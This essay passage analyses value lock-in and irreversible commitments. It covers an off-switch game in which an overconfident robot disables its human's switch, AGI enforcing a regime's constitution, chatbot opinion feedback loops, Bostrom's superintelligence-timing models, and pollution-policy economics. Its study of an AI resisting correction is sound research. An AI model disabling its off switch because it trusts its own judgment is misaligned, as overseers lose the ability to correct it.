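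The calculation also applies to people. A ruler who is certain of a doctrine expects to learn nothing from a critic, and sees a critic who is sometimes wrong only as a source of mistakes. This gives the ruler a reason to silence the critic, even if the ruler cares only about the citizens' good.

### Mistaken priors

The robot computes Δ from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the action is good only 60 percent of the time, but the robot is 99 percent sure it is good, and the human errs 5 percent of the time. The robot calculates that letting the human decide is worth 9.4 and acting at once is worth 9.8, so it disables the switch. Letting the human decide is actually worth 5.5, and acting at once is worth 2. The robot loses 3.5 on average because its mistake about the action also makes it underestimate the benefit of letting the human decide.

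Making the robot uncertain about what people want doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that they want cheap power or that they want fishing, when they really want an unspoiled landscape. As it watches what people do, it may become nearly certain of whichever possibility fits their behaviour better. It will then treat an order to stop as a human error. So the robot stays open to correction only while it is uncertain, and correction leads it to the right answer only if that answer is among those it considers.

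Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left such misspecified beliefs to future work. They also noted that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source, and then decide for itself.

One response is to have the robot always reserve some probability for accounts it has not thought of. This helps only if the reserve is large enough. By the rule above, a 1 percent reserve would not make the robot defer to a human who errs 5 percent of the time. Another response is to give other people a power to intervene that does not depend on the agent's opinion of them. Courts, elections and rules for amending a constitution do this, and they work even when the people in charge are certain they are right.

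### Clauses, dissent and successors

People who want to protect their values from revision therefore have an interest in weakening those institutions. They may also write a clause that nobody can amend. The German constitution of 1949 permanently forbids amendments that would weaken its protection of human dignity. Until 1808, the United States Constitution forbade amending a clause that kept Congress from banning the import of slaves. Such a clause can protect a good value or a terrible one, because it rules out a change before anyone has considered the reasons for it.

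Rulers can also suppress the people who would point out a mistake. MacAskill's Forethought essay lists many attempts. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and required everyone to attend Catholic Mass. But she could not control what her successor believed, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics.

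MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and thinks moral progress may depend on the same process. If parents could choose their children's values, or companies could design digital minds that shared current values, that source of progress might disappear. A dictator who could choose citizens' values would not need to watch them, since they would never want to rebel.

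An unamendable clause stops people from correcting a mistake they have noticed, so a regime that forbids amendment but allows dissent may face years of protest. Suppressing critics and controlling successors' values both keep people from noticing the mistake. A regime that controls its successors' values may face no protest, which makes its mistakes harder to detect.

### What might make lock-in durable

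So far, rulers have died, misjudged events or lost wars. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's, could remove some of these limits. As MacAskill summarises the argument, a dominant government could write a constitution and train an AGI to understand it and want to enforce it. It would give the AGI control of the police and the army, and store copies in several places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. If later versions seemed to be drifting from their purpose, officials could restart an original copy and have it check them. This would be like bringing back the people who wrote a constitution whenever judges disagreed about what it meant.

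MacAskill adds several other developments that could make values last. Leaders might live indefinitely, and people might alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs. Rivals might be unable to dislodge one another if defence became much easier than attack, particularly between distant star systems. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, new technology would no longer upset the existing order.

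A regime need not have all this from the start. MacAskill supposes that a world government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each term is twice as long as the last and the regime has a 90 percent chance of surviving each one, it has a 48 percent chance of lasting seven terms, or 1,270 years. If its terms stayed at 10 years, it would need to survive 127 of them to last as long, and its chance of doing so would be less than two in a million. Even with doubling terms, the regime will almost certainly fall eventually unless its chance of surviving each term keeps rising towards 100 percent.

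MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through causes other than extinction or AI takeover. This personal estimate assumes that AGI is likely to arrive within our lifetimes and lead to very rapid technological change. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a related danger, that AGI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, which he describes as unlikely but very serious.

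Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that remain stable for billions of years, but he considers this one of the weakest points in his argument. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". It had no detailed technical report behind it, though he linked to informal notes by Riedel. Riedel also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, so the two arguments are not fully independent.

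It is also uncertain whether the enforcing AGI could keep its own values fixed. If its values are separate from the rest of its thinking, it could learn new facts without changing them. But people's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's are too, new experiences might gradually change what it wants. Restoring an old copy would undo the drift, but that copy would know nothing about the circumstances it had to judge. Two copies might also interpret the constitution differently in an unforeseen case. These doubts make it less likely that the values would be preserved perfectly, but a regime that drifted slowly among bad values would still be a disaster.

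### Lock-in without a ruler

People may also become stuck with false beliefs even when nobody is trying to make those beliefs permanent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this could happen through chatbots that learn from their users. Users adopt opinions from the chatbot, and its developers then train the next version on what users write. The new version repeats users' opinions back to them, and they mistake this for independent support.

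In the formal model, a group of users estimate an unknown number. Each of them keeps receiving private measurements, which are noisy but correct on average, and consults the same chatbot. Let N be the number of users plus the chatbot. The chatbot weights each user's stated confidence by λ₁, and each user weights the chatbot's by λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

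the users count their own earlier opinions again and again, and their confidence grows faster than new evidence can correct it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then settles on a false answer with probability 1. At or below the threshold, it finds the truth.

With 100 users, the group passes the threshold if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the condition fairly weak, though they acknowledge that people may give less weight to each opinion in a larger group. If the chatbot instead gives each user a weight of 0.01, and so relies on their average confidence, the left side of the condition equals λ₂. The group then goes wrong only if users trust the chatbot more than their own evidence.

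Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to simulate 100 people's opinions on four topics from a debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, every simulated person consulted an "authority", the same model summarising the group's opinions, and then updated their own view according to how much they had been told to trust it. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, they began divided between two camps and were almost identical after 200 rounds. This is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated people received no new facts and had instructions to trust the authority.

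Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages, selected those related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. They then tested whether variety declined over time and whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A sudden turn would be harder to attribute to gradual changes in who was using the site.

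On the main measure, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three version changes that Qiu and colleagues could examine, though other measures gave a different result for one of them. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers say they are not sure why the drops occurred. Even if the updates caused the drops, people who write about fewer topics have not necessarily changed their beliefs, let alone become unable to change them again.

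### The reversal rate

Few mistakes are either easy to undo or completely permanent. The *reversal rate*, h, measures where a commitment lies between these extremes. It is the yearly chance that people notice and undo a mistake that is still in place. Suppose the mistake does harm D each year, and people discount future harm at a rate r. After t years, the mistake is still in place with probability e⁻ʰᵗ, and harm at that time counts for e⁻ʳᵗ of harm today. Adding up De⁻⁽ʳ⁺ʰ⁾ᵗ over all future time gives the expected loss:

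L = D/(r + h).

People disagree about the right discount rate, but at 2 percent the losses are as follows.

| Reversal rate, h | Average time until reversal | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 50D |
| 1% | 100 years | 33D |
| 5% | 20 years | 14.3D |
| 10% | 10 years | 8.3D |
| 50% | 2 years | 1.9D |

A mistake that nobody will ever undo therefore does about six times as much harm as one with a 10 percent chance of reversal each year. Raising that chance from 0 to 1 percent prevents 17D of harm, while raising it from 10 to 11 percent prevents only 0.6D. If people can make only one commitment easier to undo, they should usually choose the one closest to permanent.

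This loss can replace L in the rule for waiting, pqL > C. If the chance of a mistake is 0.2 and inquiry would reveal it half the time, waiting is worth up to 5D when the commitment is permanent, but only up to 0.83D, or about ten months of the harm, when the reversal rate is 10 percent.

If undoing the mistake has its own cost, c, the expected loss rises by hc/(r + h). At a reversal rate of 10 percent, a reversal cost of 5D adds 4.2D and brings the total to 12.5D.

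Uncertainty about h makes the expected loss from a commitment higher than it would be if h were known to equal its average. Suppose a law is equally likely to be permanent or to have a reversal rate of 20 percent. The average rate is 10 percent, but the expected loss is 27D, compared with 8.3D if the rate were known to be 10 percent, because nearly all of the expected loss comes from the case in which the law is permanent.

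To correct a mistake, people must first notice it and then undo it. Suppose each step takes 10 years on average. The expected loss is then about 15D. If either step never happens, the loss is 50D, however quick or easy the other would be. A free press is therefore of limited use if the constitution can't be amended. An easy amendment procedure is also of limited use if all citizens have learned to approve of the mistake.

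### Sunset and amendment clauses

An amendment clause raises h by giving people a lawful way to undo a mistake, but the effect depends on how many votes it requires. Suppose opponents of a mistaken law gain a simple majority at a rate of 20 percent a year, but a two-thirds majority at only 2 percent a year. The expected loss is 4.5D if a simple majority can repeal the law and 25D if repeal takes two thirds. Even a demanding procedure can work. The American states ratified a ban on alcohol as a constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed it with another in 1933.

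A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless people renew it. Its supporters then have to win a vote to keep the law, whereas without the clause its opponents would have to win a vote to repeal it. If a mistaken law comes up for renewal every 10 years and nobody can repeal it in between, the expected loss from it at a discount rate of 2 percent depends on how likely people are to renew it each time.

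| Chance of renewal at each vote | Expected loss | Equivalent reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1D | 9.0% |
| 50% | 15.3D | 4.5% |
| 90% | 34D | 0.9% |
| 100% | 50D | 0 |

A sunset clause does little if legislators renew laws out of habit, but it can do more when opinion has already shifted. The clause in the US Constitution that protected the import of slaves had an expiry date, and Congress's ban on the imports took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed it. Slavery itself, which had no expiry date, lasted until 1865.

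Making commitments easier to reverse also endangers sound ones. Suppose a commitment has an 80 percent chance of being sound and bringing 1 unit of benefit a year, and a 20 percent chance of being a mistake that does 1 unit of harm a year. If nobody can undo it, it is worth 30 units on average. A clause that led people to reverse mistakes at a rate of 10 percent a year, but also to abandon sound commitments at a rate of 1 percent a year, would reduce this to 25. If the mistake did 10 units of harm a year, the same clause would turn an expected loss of 60 units into a gain of 10. A constitution can therefore reserve short expiry dates for the provisions that would do the most harm if they were wrong, and leave the others in force until there are enough votes to change them.

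## How large delay costs and permanent losses are

The formula D/(r + h) gives the loss from a mistaken commitment as a multiple of D, the harm it does each year. How D compares with the cost of delay depends on whose losses count. On an *impersonal* view, people who might live in the future count as well as people alive today. On the kind of *person-affecting* view discussed here, only people who already exist count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed delay against disaster on each view, in papers 23 years apart, and reached very different answers.

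### Lives that never begin

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives are forgone if people settle space later than they could. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so delay wastes energy that could have supported lives. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that computers powered by a single star could run about 10²⁵ human minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay forgoes about 10³⁸ lives. He also made an estimate without simulated minds, in which ten billion people could live around each star and a century of delay forgoes about 10²³ lives.

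Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. He defined an *existential risk* as a threat of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which includes some kinds of value lock-in. A delay loses a few centuries of a future that could last as long as the galaxies, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. If that future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of it, which is also the expected loss from one percentage point of existential risk. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom held that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

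The number of lives per century cancels out of this comparison. Ten million years is 1 percent of a billion years whether a century holds 10³⁸ lives or 10²³, so even if Bostrom's population estimates are absurdly high, that alone is no reason to reject his conclusion.

Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach, because the expansion of space carries them away. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, estimates the loss at about one part in five billion each year. A figure from Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, allows a rough check. Light leaving Earth now can eventually reach galaxies currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. Light leaving a year later will fall short of that distance by about one light year. Since volume grows with the cube of the radius, the yearly loss is about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion.

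At Ord's rate, a century of delay loses one fifty-millionth of the reachable universe, and losing 1 percent would take about 50 million years. These figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating. Ord cautions that this is not settled, and that the limits he describes may not apply if the acceleration does not continue.

### What the ten million years depend on

Suppose each year of delay reduces the future's value by a fraction ℓ. If humanity is otherwise almost certain to survive, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to about 0.01/ℓ years.

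| What a year of waiting costs | Yearly share, ℓ | Delay worth one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies moving out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| One year of a billion-year future | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Discounting at 0.1% a year | 1 in 1,000 | 10 years |
| Discounting at 1% a year | 1 in 100 | 1 year |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 3 in 100 | 4 months |

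If humanity has only a 10 percent chance of surviving, each delay in the last column is nearly ten times as long, because raising that chance from 10 to 11 percent increases the expected value of the future by a tenth.

Bostrom's result holds only if a life counts equally whenever it is lived. With any positive discount rate, even a permanent loss is finite, as the formula D/(r + h) implies. At a rate of 1 percent a year, the loss from a permanent mistake is only about 100 times the loss from a year's delay, instead of a billion times.

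Discounting also lowers the value of future lives relative to present ones. At 1 percent a year, 10³⁸ lives count for no more than ten billion present ones if they begin about 6,400 years from now. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so at that rate almost nothing beyond our neighbourhood matters. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because they see no reason why a person's suffering should matter less for coming later. But they still have to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct during the delay. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent reduces the delay worth accepting to about 10 years, just as a discount rate of 0.1 percent does.

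The result also assumes that value is additive, so that twice as many good lives are twice as good. Weakening this assumption somewhat makes little difference to the comparison between delay and risk. If the value of the future grew only with the square root of its length, a delay of about 20 million years would lose 1 percent of that value. An upper limit on value matters more, because it makes the interests of people alive today significant. With 10³⁸ lives a century and no limit, their interests would be too small to notice. But suppose the whole future can never be worth more than 100 times what they have at stake. Reducing risk by one percentage point is then worth as much as they have at stake, and a delay that made them lose all of it would cancel the gain.

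Finally, the catastrophe has to be permanent. If civilisation collapsed and took 10,000 years to recover, it would lose only one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. Similarly, if a regime locked in its values and suppressed everything valuable for a million years, that would be worse than anything in history, but on this accounting civilisation would lose only 0.1 percent of its future. Some utilitarians also dispute which catastrophes would destroy all value. An asteroid that killed all complex life would do so, but if AI systems replaced humanity and had good lives, an impartial utilitarian might count much of the future's value as preserved.

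### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be best for people alive today, leaving aside future generations. Superintelligence might cure ageing or kill everyone. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

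He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. An immediate launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

The cut-off depends on the ratio of the two lifespans, and would fall to 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years. It also depends on how much people value very long lives. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He therefore tries a measure based on health economics research, in which each added year is worth less than the one before. If we treat 40 and 1,400 years as fixed lengths, that measure lowers the cut-off only to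 about 93 percent. The cut-off is 50 percent for someone who considers 1,400 years just twice as good as 40.

### How long existing people should wait

The launch could also be delayed, since safety research may reduce the danger. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before the launch (1/40), and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400). Suppose the chance of catastrophe, p, starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate k, so that after t years it is p₀e⁻ᵏᵗ.

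For someone still alive, waiting slightly longer has two benefits. The launch becomes safer, which is worth kp/m₁ years of life for each year of waiting, and the person also lives through the wait itself, which adds one year per year. But they may die before the launch and miss the long life it might have given them, at a cost of m₀(1 − p)/m₁. When the risk is 50 percent and k is 0.1, waiting brings 70 + 1 years and costs 17.5, so it is clearly worthwhile. Benefits and costs balance when

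kp + m₁ = m₀(1 − p).

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀).

If the starting risk p₀ is higher than p*, the best wait is ln(p₀/p*)/k years. Bostrom derives the same result in an appendix by maximising total expected life-years. He describes progress by g, the fraction of the risk that research removes each year, so k = −ln(1 − g). At a k of 0.1, the risk falls by about 9.5 percent a year, and at a k of 0.5, it falls by about 39 percent.

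| Rate of progress, k | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 0.1 | 19% | 4 months | 9.5 years | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 2.9 years | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| 2.3 | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Fast progress shortens the wait because the risk soon becomes small. With a starting risk of 50 percent, no steady rate of progress justifies waiting more than about 9.6 years. If the rate, k, is below about 0.024, progress is too slow to justify any wait, and the best choice on these assumptions is to launch at once despite a 50 percent chance that everyone dies.

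Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after a launch becomes possible, when researchers can study the finished system, and to slow once they have solved the easier problems. The threshold p* rises as k falls, so people should stop waiting when the rapid gains end. If the risk is 10 percent, they should wait while research removes 70 percent of it a year, because p* is then about 2 percent. When the rate drops to 5 percent a year, p* rises to 32 percent and they should launch.

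### Why discounting can work either way

Discounting increased the loss from delay relative to the loss from catastrophe in the impersonal comparison, but it can have the opposite effect for existing people. A discount rate ρ lowers the launch threshold to (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀ + ρ) and so lengthens the wait, because most of the years that a successful launch adds are centuries away and discounting removes nearly all their weight, whereas a catastrophe would take years that people are about to live.

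But superintelligence might also make life better. Someone who discounts the future will be impatient for this improvement, because it would begin right after launch. The table shows the best wait when the starting risk is 50 percent and k is 0.1.

| Quality of life after launch | Wait without discounting | Wait at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.5 years | 11.6 years |
| Twice as good | 9.3 years | 6.7 years |
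| Ten times as good | 9.2 years | 4.0 years |

At this rate of progress, discounting starts to shorten the wait once life after the launch is about 24 percent better than life before it. But a better life shortens the wait only up to a point. Without discounting, people should wait 9.2 years even if the prize is infinitely valuable, because they can enjoy it only if they survive the launch. As in *Astronomical Waste*, the size of the prize nearly cancels out, so the decision depends mostly on how much of it people would lose by waiting and how much they would risk by launching too early.

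### How fast the losses from waiting accumulate

A constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many deaths early. At that rate, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, based on 170,000 deaths a day. Most people are too young to be likely to die soon, so a short delay harms existing people only about a third as much as the constant rate implies.

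The derivation of p* also works if m₀ is the death rate at the time of the decision, and this correction does not change whose lives count. If that rate is 0.8 percent and k is 0.1, the threshold p* falls from 19 to 7 percent, and the recommended wait from a starting risk of 50 percent grows from 9.5 years to about 20. The true wait would be slightly shorter because the death rate among the same group of people rises as they age.

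Bostrom mentions a related rule from Binder (2021), who weighed the danger of the launch against the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. The best moment to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals this background risk, δ (delta). If "improvement" means growth in the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, then kp/(1 − p) = δ, and the threshold is

p* = δ/(k + δ).

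This is Bostrom's threshold for an infinitely long life after launch, with a person's risk of death replaced by humanity's risk of extinction. An individual's death no longer affects when to launch, because others can still enjoy the future.

| What people lose by waiting | Yearly loss | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 50% risk, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
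| Existing lives, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 7% | about 20 years |
| All of humanity's future, at an assumed extinction risk | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Only galaxies moving out of reach | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 500 million | 193 years |

Even in the last row, the best delay is about two centuries, although reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 50 million years. When risk falls exponentially, two centuries remove almost all of it. The delays in *Astronomical Waste* are the longest that a given reduction in risk could justify, and there is no reason to wait that long if research can achieve the reduction sooner. If progress stalled while some risk remained, the impersonal view could recommend a far longer delay, but only if waiting would eventually reduce the risk further.

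### Applying the rule to values

In Bostrom's model, a failed launch kills everyone, whereas people could live for centuries under mistaken values. To apply the rule to a commitment about values, we redefine p as the chance that the commitment is mistaken and k as the rate at which inquiry reduces that chance. The threshold becomes p*/s, where s is the share of a good outcome's value that a mistake would lose. If everyone dies, s is 1.

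If a mistaken commitment loses half the value of a good one, s is 0.5 and people should commit when the chance of a mistake falls to 39 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes 2.5 years if k is 0.1 and the other numbers are Bostrom's. But s can be greater than 1, because some futures are worse than death. Several critics of the paper worry that powerful people will use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a future is as bad as a good one is good, s is 2, the threshold is about 10 percent, and the wait is 16 years.

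Being able to reverse a mistake reduces s. Suppose people who can expect to live 1,400 years have a 1 percent chance each year of noticing and undoing the mistake. They would then spend an average of about 93 years under it, and s would be only 0.07 even if those years were worthless. The threshold would exceed 100 percent, so they should commit at once, because avoiding the mistake would not be worth the deaths that a delay would bring.

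Moral inquiry is also likely to progress more slowly than safety research, because researchers can test machines, while moral views often take generations to change. Suppose inquiry halves the chance of moral error every 30 years, which makes k about 0.023. On Bostrom's assumptions, with s at 1 and a 50 percent initial chance of error, this is slightly too slow to justify any delay. Under Binder's rule, with an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, the same rate justifies waiting about 108 years. Whether a century of moral reflection is worthwhile can therefore depend entirely on whether future people count. On either view, waiting becomes useless once the only errors left are ones all the inquirers share.

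A strictly person-affecting view also leaves out most victims of a lasting lock-in, because they have not been born yet. Existing people would have a large stake in their society's distant future only if they expected to live for centuries. If they do not, they have less reason on this view to hurry or to worry about a lock-in that would outlast them.

### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

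In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to the exclusion of future generations, which he finds especially surprising from Bostrom. In 2013, Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. Haggstrom was uneasy about politicians taking that claim literally, and he fears they will do the same with the new paper.

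Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. Many people want humanity to continue, whatever happens to them. Haggstrom guesses that most people, if asked, would refuse even a 1 percent risk of human extinction for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the guess is plausible enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims to be acting in people's interests. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

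Another critic starts from footnote 21 of the paper, where Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected fraction of people who die. At the 97 percent cut-off, the calculation then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the first one worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

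Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure is only the risk below which a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant to call such a risk acceptable. His later models allow for diminishing returns to longer life, and he discusses how the gains and losses would be distributed. He added that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology develop, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives.

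These replies refute the claim that Bostrom endorses a 97 percent risk, but the objection also applies to lower figures. The critic calculated that if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety improves by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic model is when the risk is still 32 percent, so the comparison with a lottery that kills nearly a third of humanity remains uncomfortable.

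Bostrom answered the complaint about future generations by saying that the person-affecting view is not his overall position. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, worth examining separately, and points out that governments already spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations. That is a fair defence of studying the view, but it also means that nobody can use the calculation to choose a launch date without first deciding how much weight future people deserve.

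Giving even a little weight to later generations can make a large difference. With a starting risk of 50 percent and k at 0.1, waiting 9.5 years gives existing people a life expectancy of about 900 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 20 years and reduce the risk at launch from 19 percent to 7 percent. Near the best launch date for existing people, further delay lowers their life expectancy only slightly because the extra safety offsets most of the loss from waiting.

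### People who die waiting

A delay can cause a finite loss for humanity and still cause permanent losses for particular people. At today's death rate, nearly 590 million people would die during a wait of 9.5 years. If launching sooner would have saved them, their loss is as permanent as any that a mistaken commitment could cause.

On an impersonal view, most of this loss can count as temporary, because others will live the good lives that these people missed. On a person-affecting view, one person's gain does not replace another's life. The same difference arises without futuristic medicine. For example, the US Constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808, which postponed a decision for about twenty years. The delay ended for the country, but many of the people whom traders shipped across the Atlantic in those years died enslaved.

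Waiting also harms some people more than others. Someone in their mid-eighties has roughly a 10 percent chance of dying each year. If the starting risk is 50 percent and k is 0.1, the rule for p* implies that they should want a launch almost at once. A healthy 20-year-old, who is unlikely to die for decades, should prefer to wait about 30 years. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off favours a shorter delay. He also notes that many old people would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and that the grandchildren might accept an earlier one to help their grandparents.

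Waiting 9.5 years may still lead to fewer deaths than launching immediately. An immediate launch with a 50 percent risk would kill four billion people on average. If the launch were delayed, nearly 590 million people would die during the wait and, with the risk down to 19 percent, about 1.4 billion more would die on average at the launch, for a total of about two billion. That is a strong argument for the delay, but its benefits go to those who live to see the launch. The people who die during the wait suffer a permanent loss, and the delay's eventual end does not make up for it.

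## When both choices are irreversible or only action teaches

For people who die during a delay, waiting is as irreversible as any commitment. A delay can also permanently harm those who survive it. While governments study how harmful global warming will be, carbon dioxide builds up in the air, and much of it will stay there for centuries. But if governments act at once, power companies will scrap coal plants and build cleaner ones, and they can't recover the money they spent if the warming turns out to be mild. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason both to emit less now and to put off the investments that would reduce emissions. In other cases waiting teaches nothing, because people can find out whether a commitment is a mistake only by making it.

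### Opposing irreversibilities

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that sewage will permanently damage a lake, at a loss of 100, unless the town builds a treatment plant for 10. The plant has no other use, so the town can't get its money back. If it builds now, it spends 10 for certain. If it waits for scientists to find out whether the danger is real, it will spend the 10 only if it is, but the damage may become permanent before they finish.

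Let p here be the chance that the danger is real, τ (tau) the chance that a real danger does its damage during the wait, L the loss and K the cost of the plant. Waiting has an expected cost of p[τL + (1 − τ)K], so building now is better when

pτ(L − K) > (1 − p)K.

The left side is the expected loss from building too late, and the right side is the expected waste from building an unneeded plant. With these numbers, the town should build now if τ is above about 26 percent. If the lake were certain to survive the wait, the town should wait, even though the damage would eventually be permanent.

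Parents who are unsure whether a minority language is worth passing on face a similar conflict. If they wait until their children are grown, the children will probably never speak it like natives. If they raise the children in it, the children can't get back the hours they might have spent on something else.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described the conflict for pollutants that accumulate. A society that expects to learn may want to emit less than it otherwise would, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves unnecessary. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, summarises an earlier three-period model by Kolstad. In that model, faster learning calls for lower initial emissions if society can recover what it spends on pollution control, but may call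 for higher or lower initial emissions if it can't recover all of it.

Kolstad then simulated both effects for greenhouse gases in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996) and found no significant effect from the accumulation of the gases. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, take this to suggest that only the irreversibility of the investment matters.

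A remark in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) helps explain why the result can hold even for a gas that lasts for centuries. Being unable to remove carbon dioxide from the air limits later generations' choices only if they would otherwise want to remove more than they emit, which Gollier and colleagues thought unlikely. If warming proves worse than expected, later generations can usually respond by cutting their own emissions further, though that may be expensive. The result could change if warming might prove so bad that ending all emissions would not be enough.

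Pindyck's own model shows how much the unrecoverable cost of a policy can matter. The yearly harm from each unit of a pollutant, θ, changes at random and never settles down. Society can end its emissions at any time but can't recover the cost. Let k be the cost of permanently ending one unit of yearly emissions, r the discount rate, α the average growth rate of θ, and δ the rate at which the pollutant decays. If every unit emitted adds one unit to the stock, ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends the policy once θ reaches

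k(r − α)(r + δ − α).

Under uncertainty, society should wait until θ reaches a multiple of this amount. The multiple is the same as for McDonald and Siegel's firm, so it is 2 if the discount rate is 4 percent, θ has no trend and its volatility is 20 percent. A long-lasting pollutant has a lower threshold because each unit does harm for longer. At a 4 percent discount rate, a pollutant that never decays has half the threshold of one that decays by 4 percent a year. But the multiple does not depend on δ, so uncertainty about the harm is a reason to delay however long the pollutant lasts.

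Pindyck assumes in this version that harm grows in proportion to the stock. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, consider losses that grow at least as fast as the square of the stock, and treat the future size of the stock, rather than the harm per unit, as uncertain. When this uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities favor opposite choices and there is no simple rule. When it is large enough, society should reduce emissions immediately, because large swings in the stock raise the average loss. For example, if the loss grows with the square of the stock, a stock that is equally likely to be 50 or 150 does 25 percent more harm on average than a steady stock of 100.

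*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) leaves out the unrecoverable cost of pollution control, an omission that should favour early cuts. Yet in the empirical model of warming that Ulph and Ulph adapted, for most parameter values governments should cut emissions less now if they expect better information than if they don't. So even when environmental damage is permanent and the cost of controlling pollution is recoverable, the prospect of learning does not necessarily favour protecting the environment.

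Dijkstra and van Soest describe a case where a rise in expected damage justifies a lower pollution tax today. Firms can buy equipment that lasts two periods, and the government will learn how harmful the pollution is before the second period begins. Higher expected damage means a higher expected tax later, so firms may buy too much equipment now. If the firms have similar investment costs, the government can prevent this by temporarily lowering the tax.

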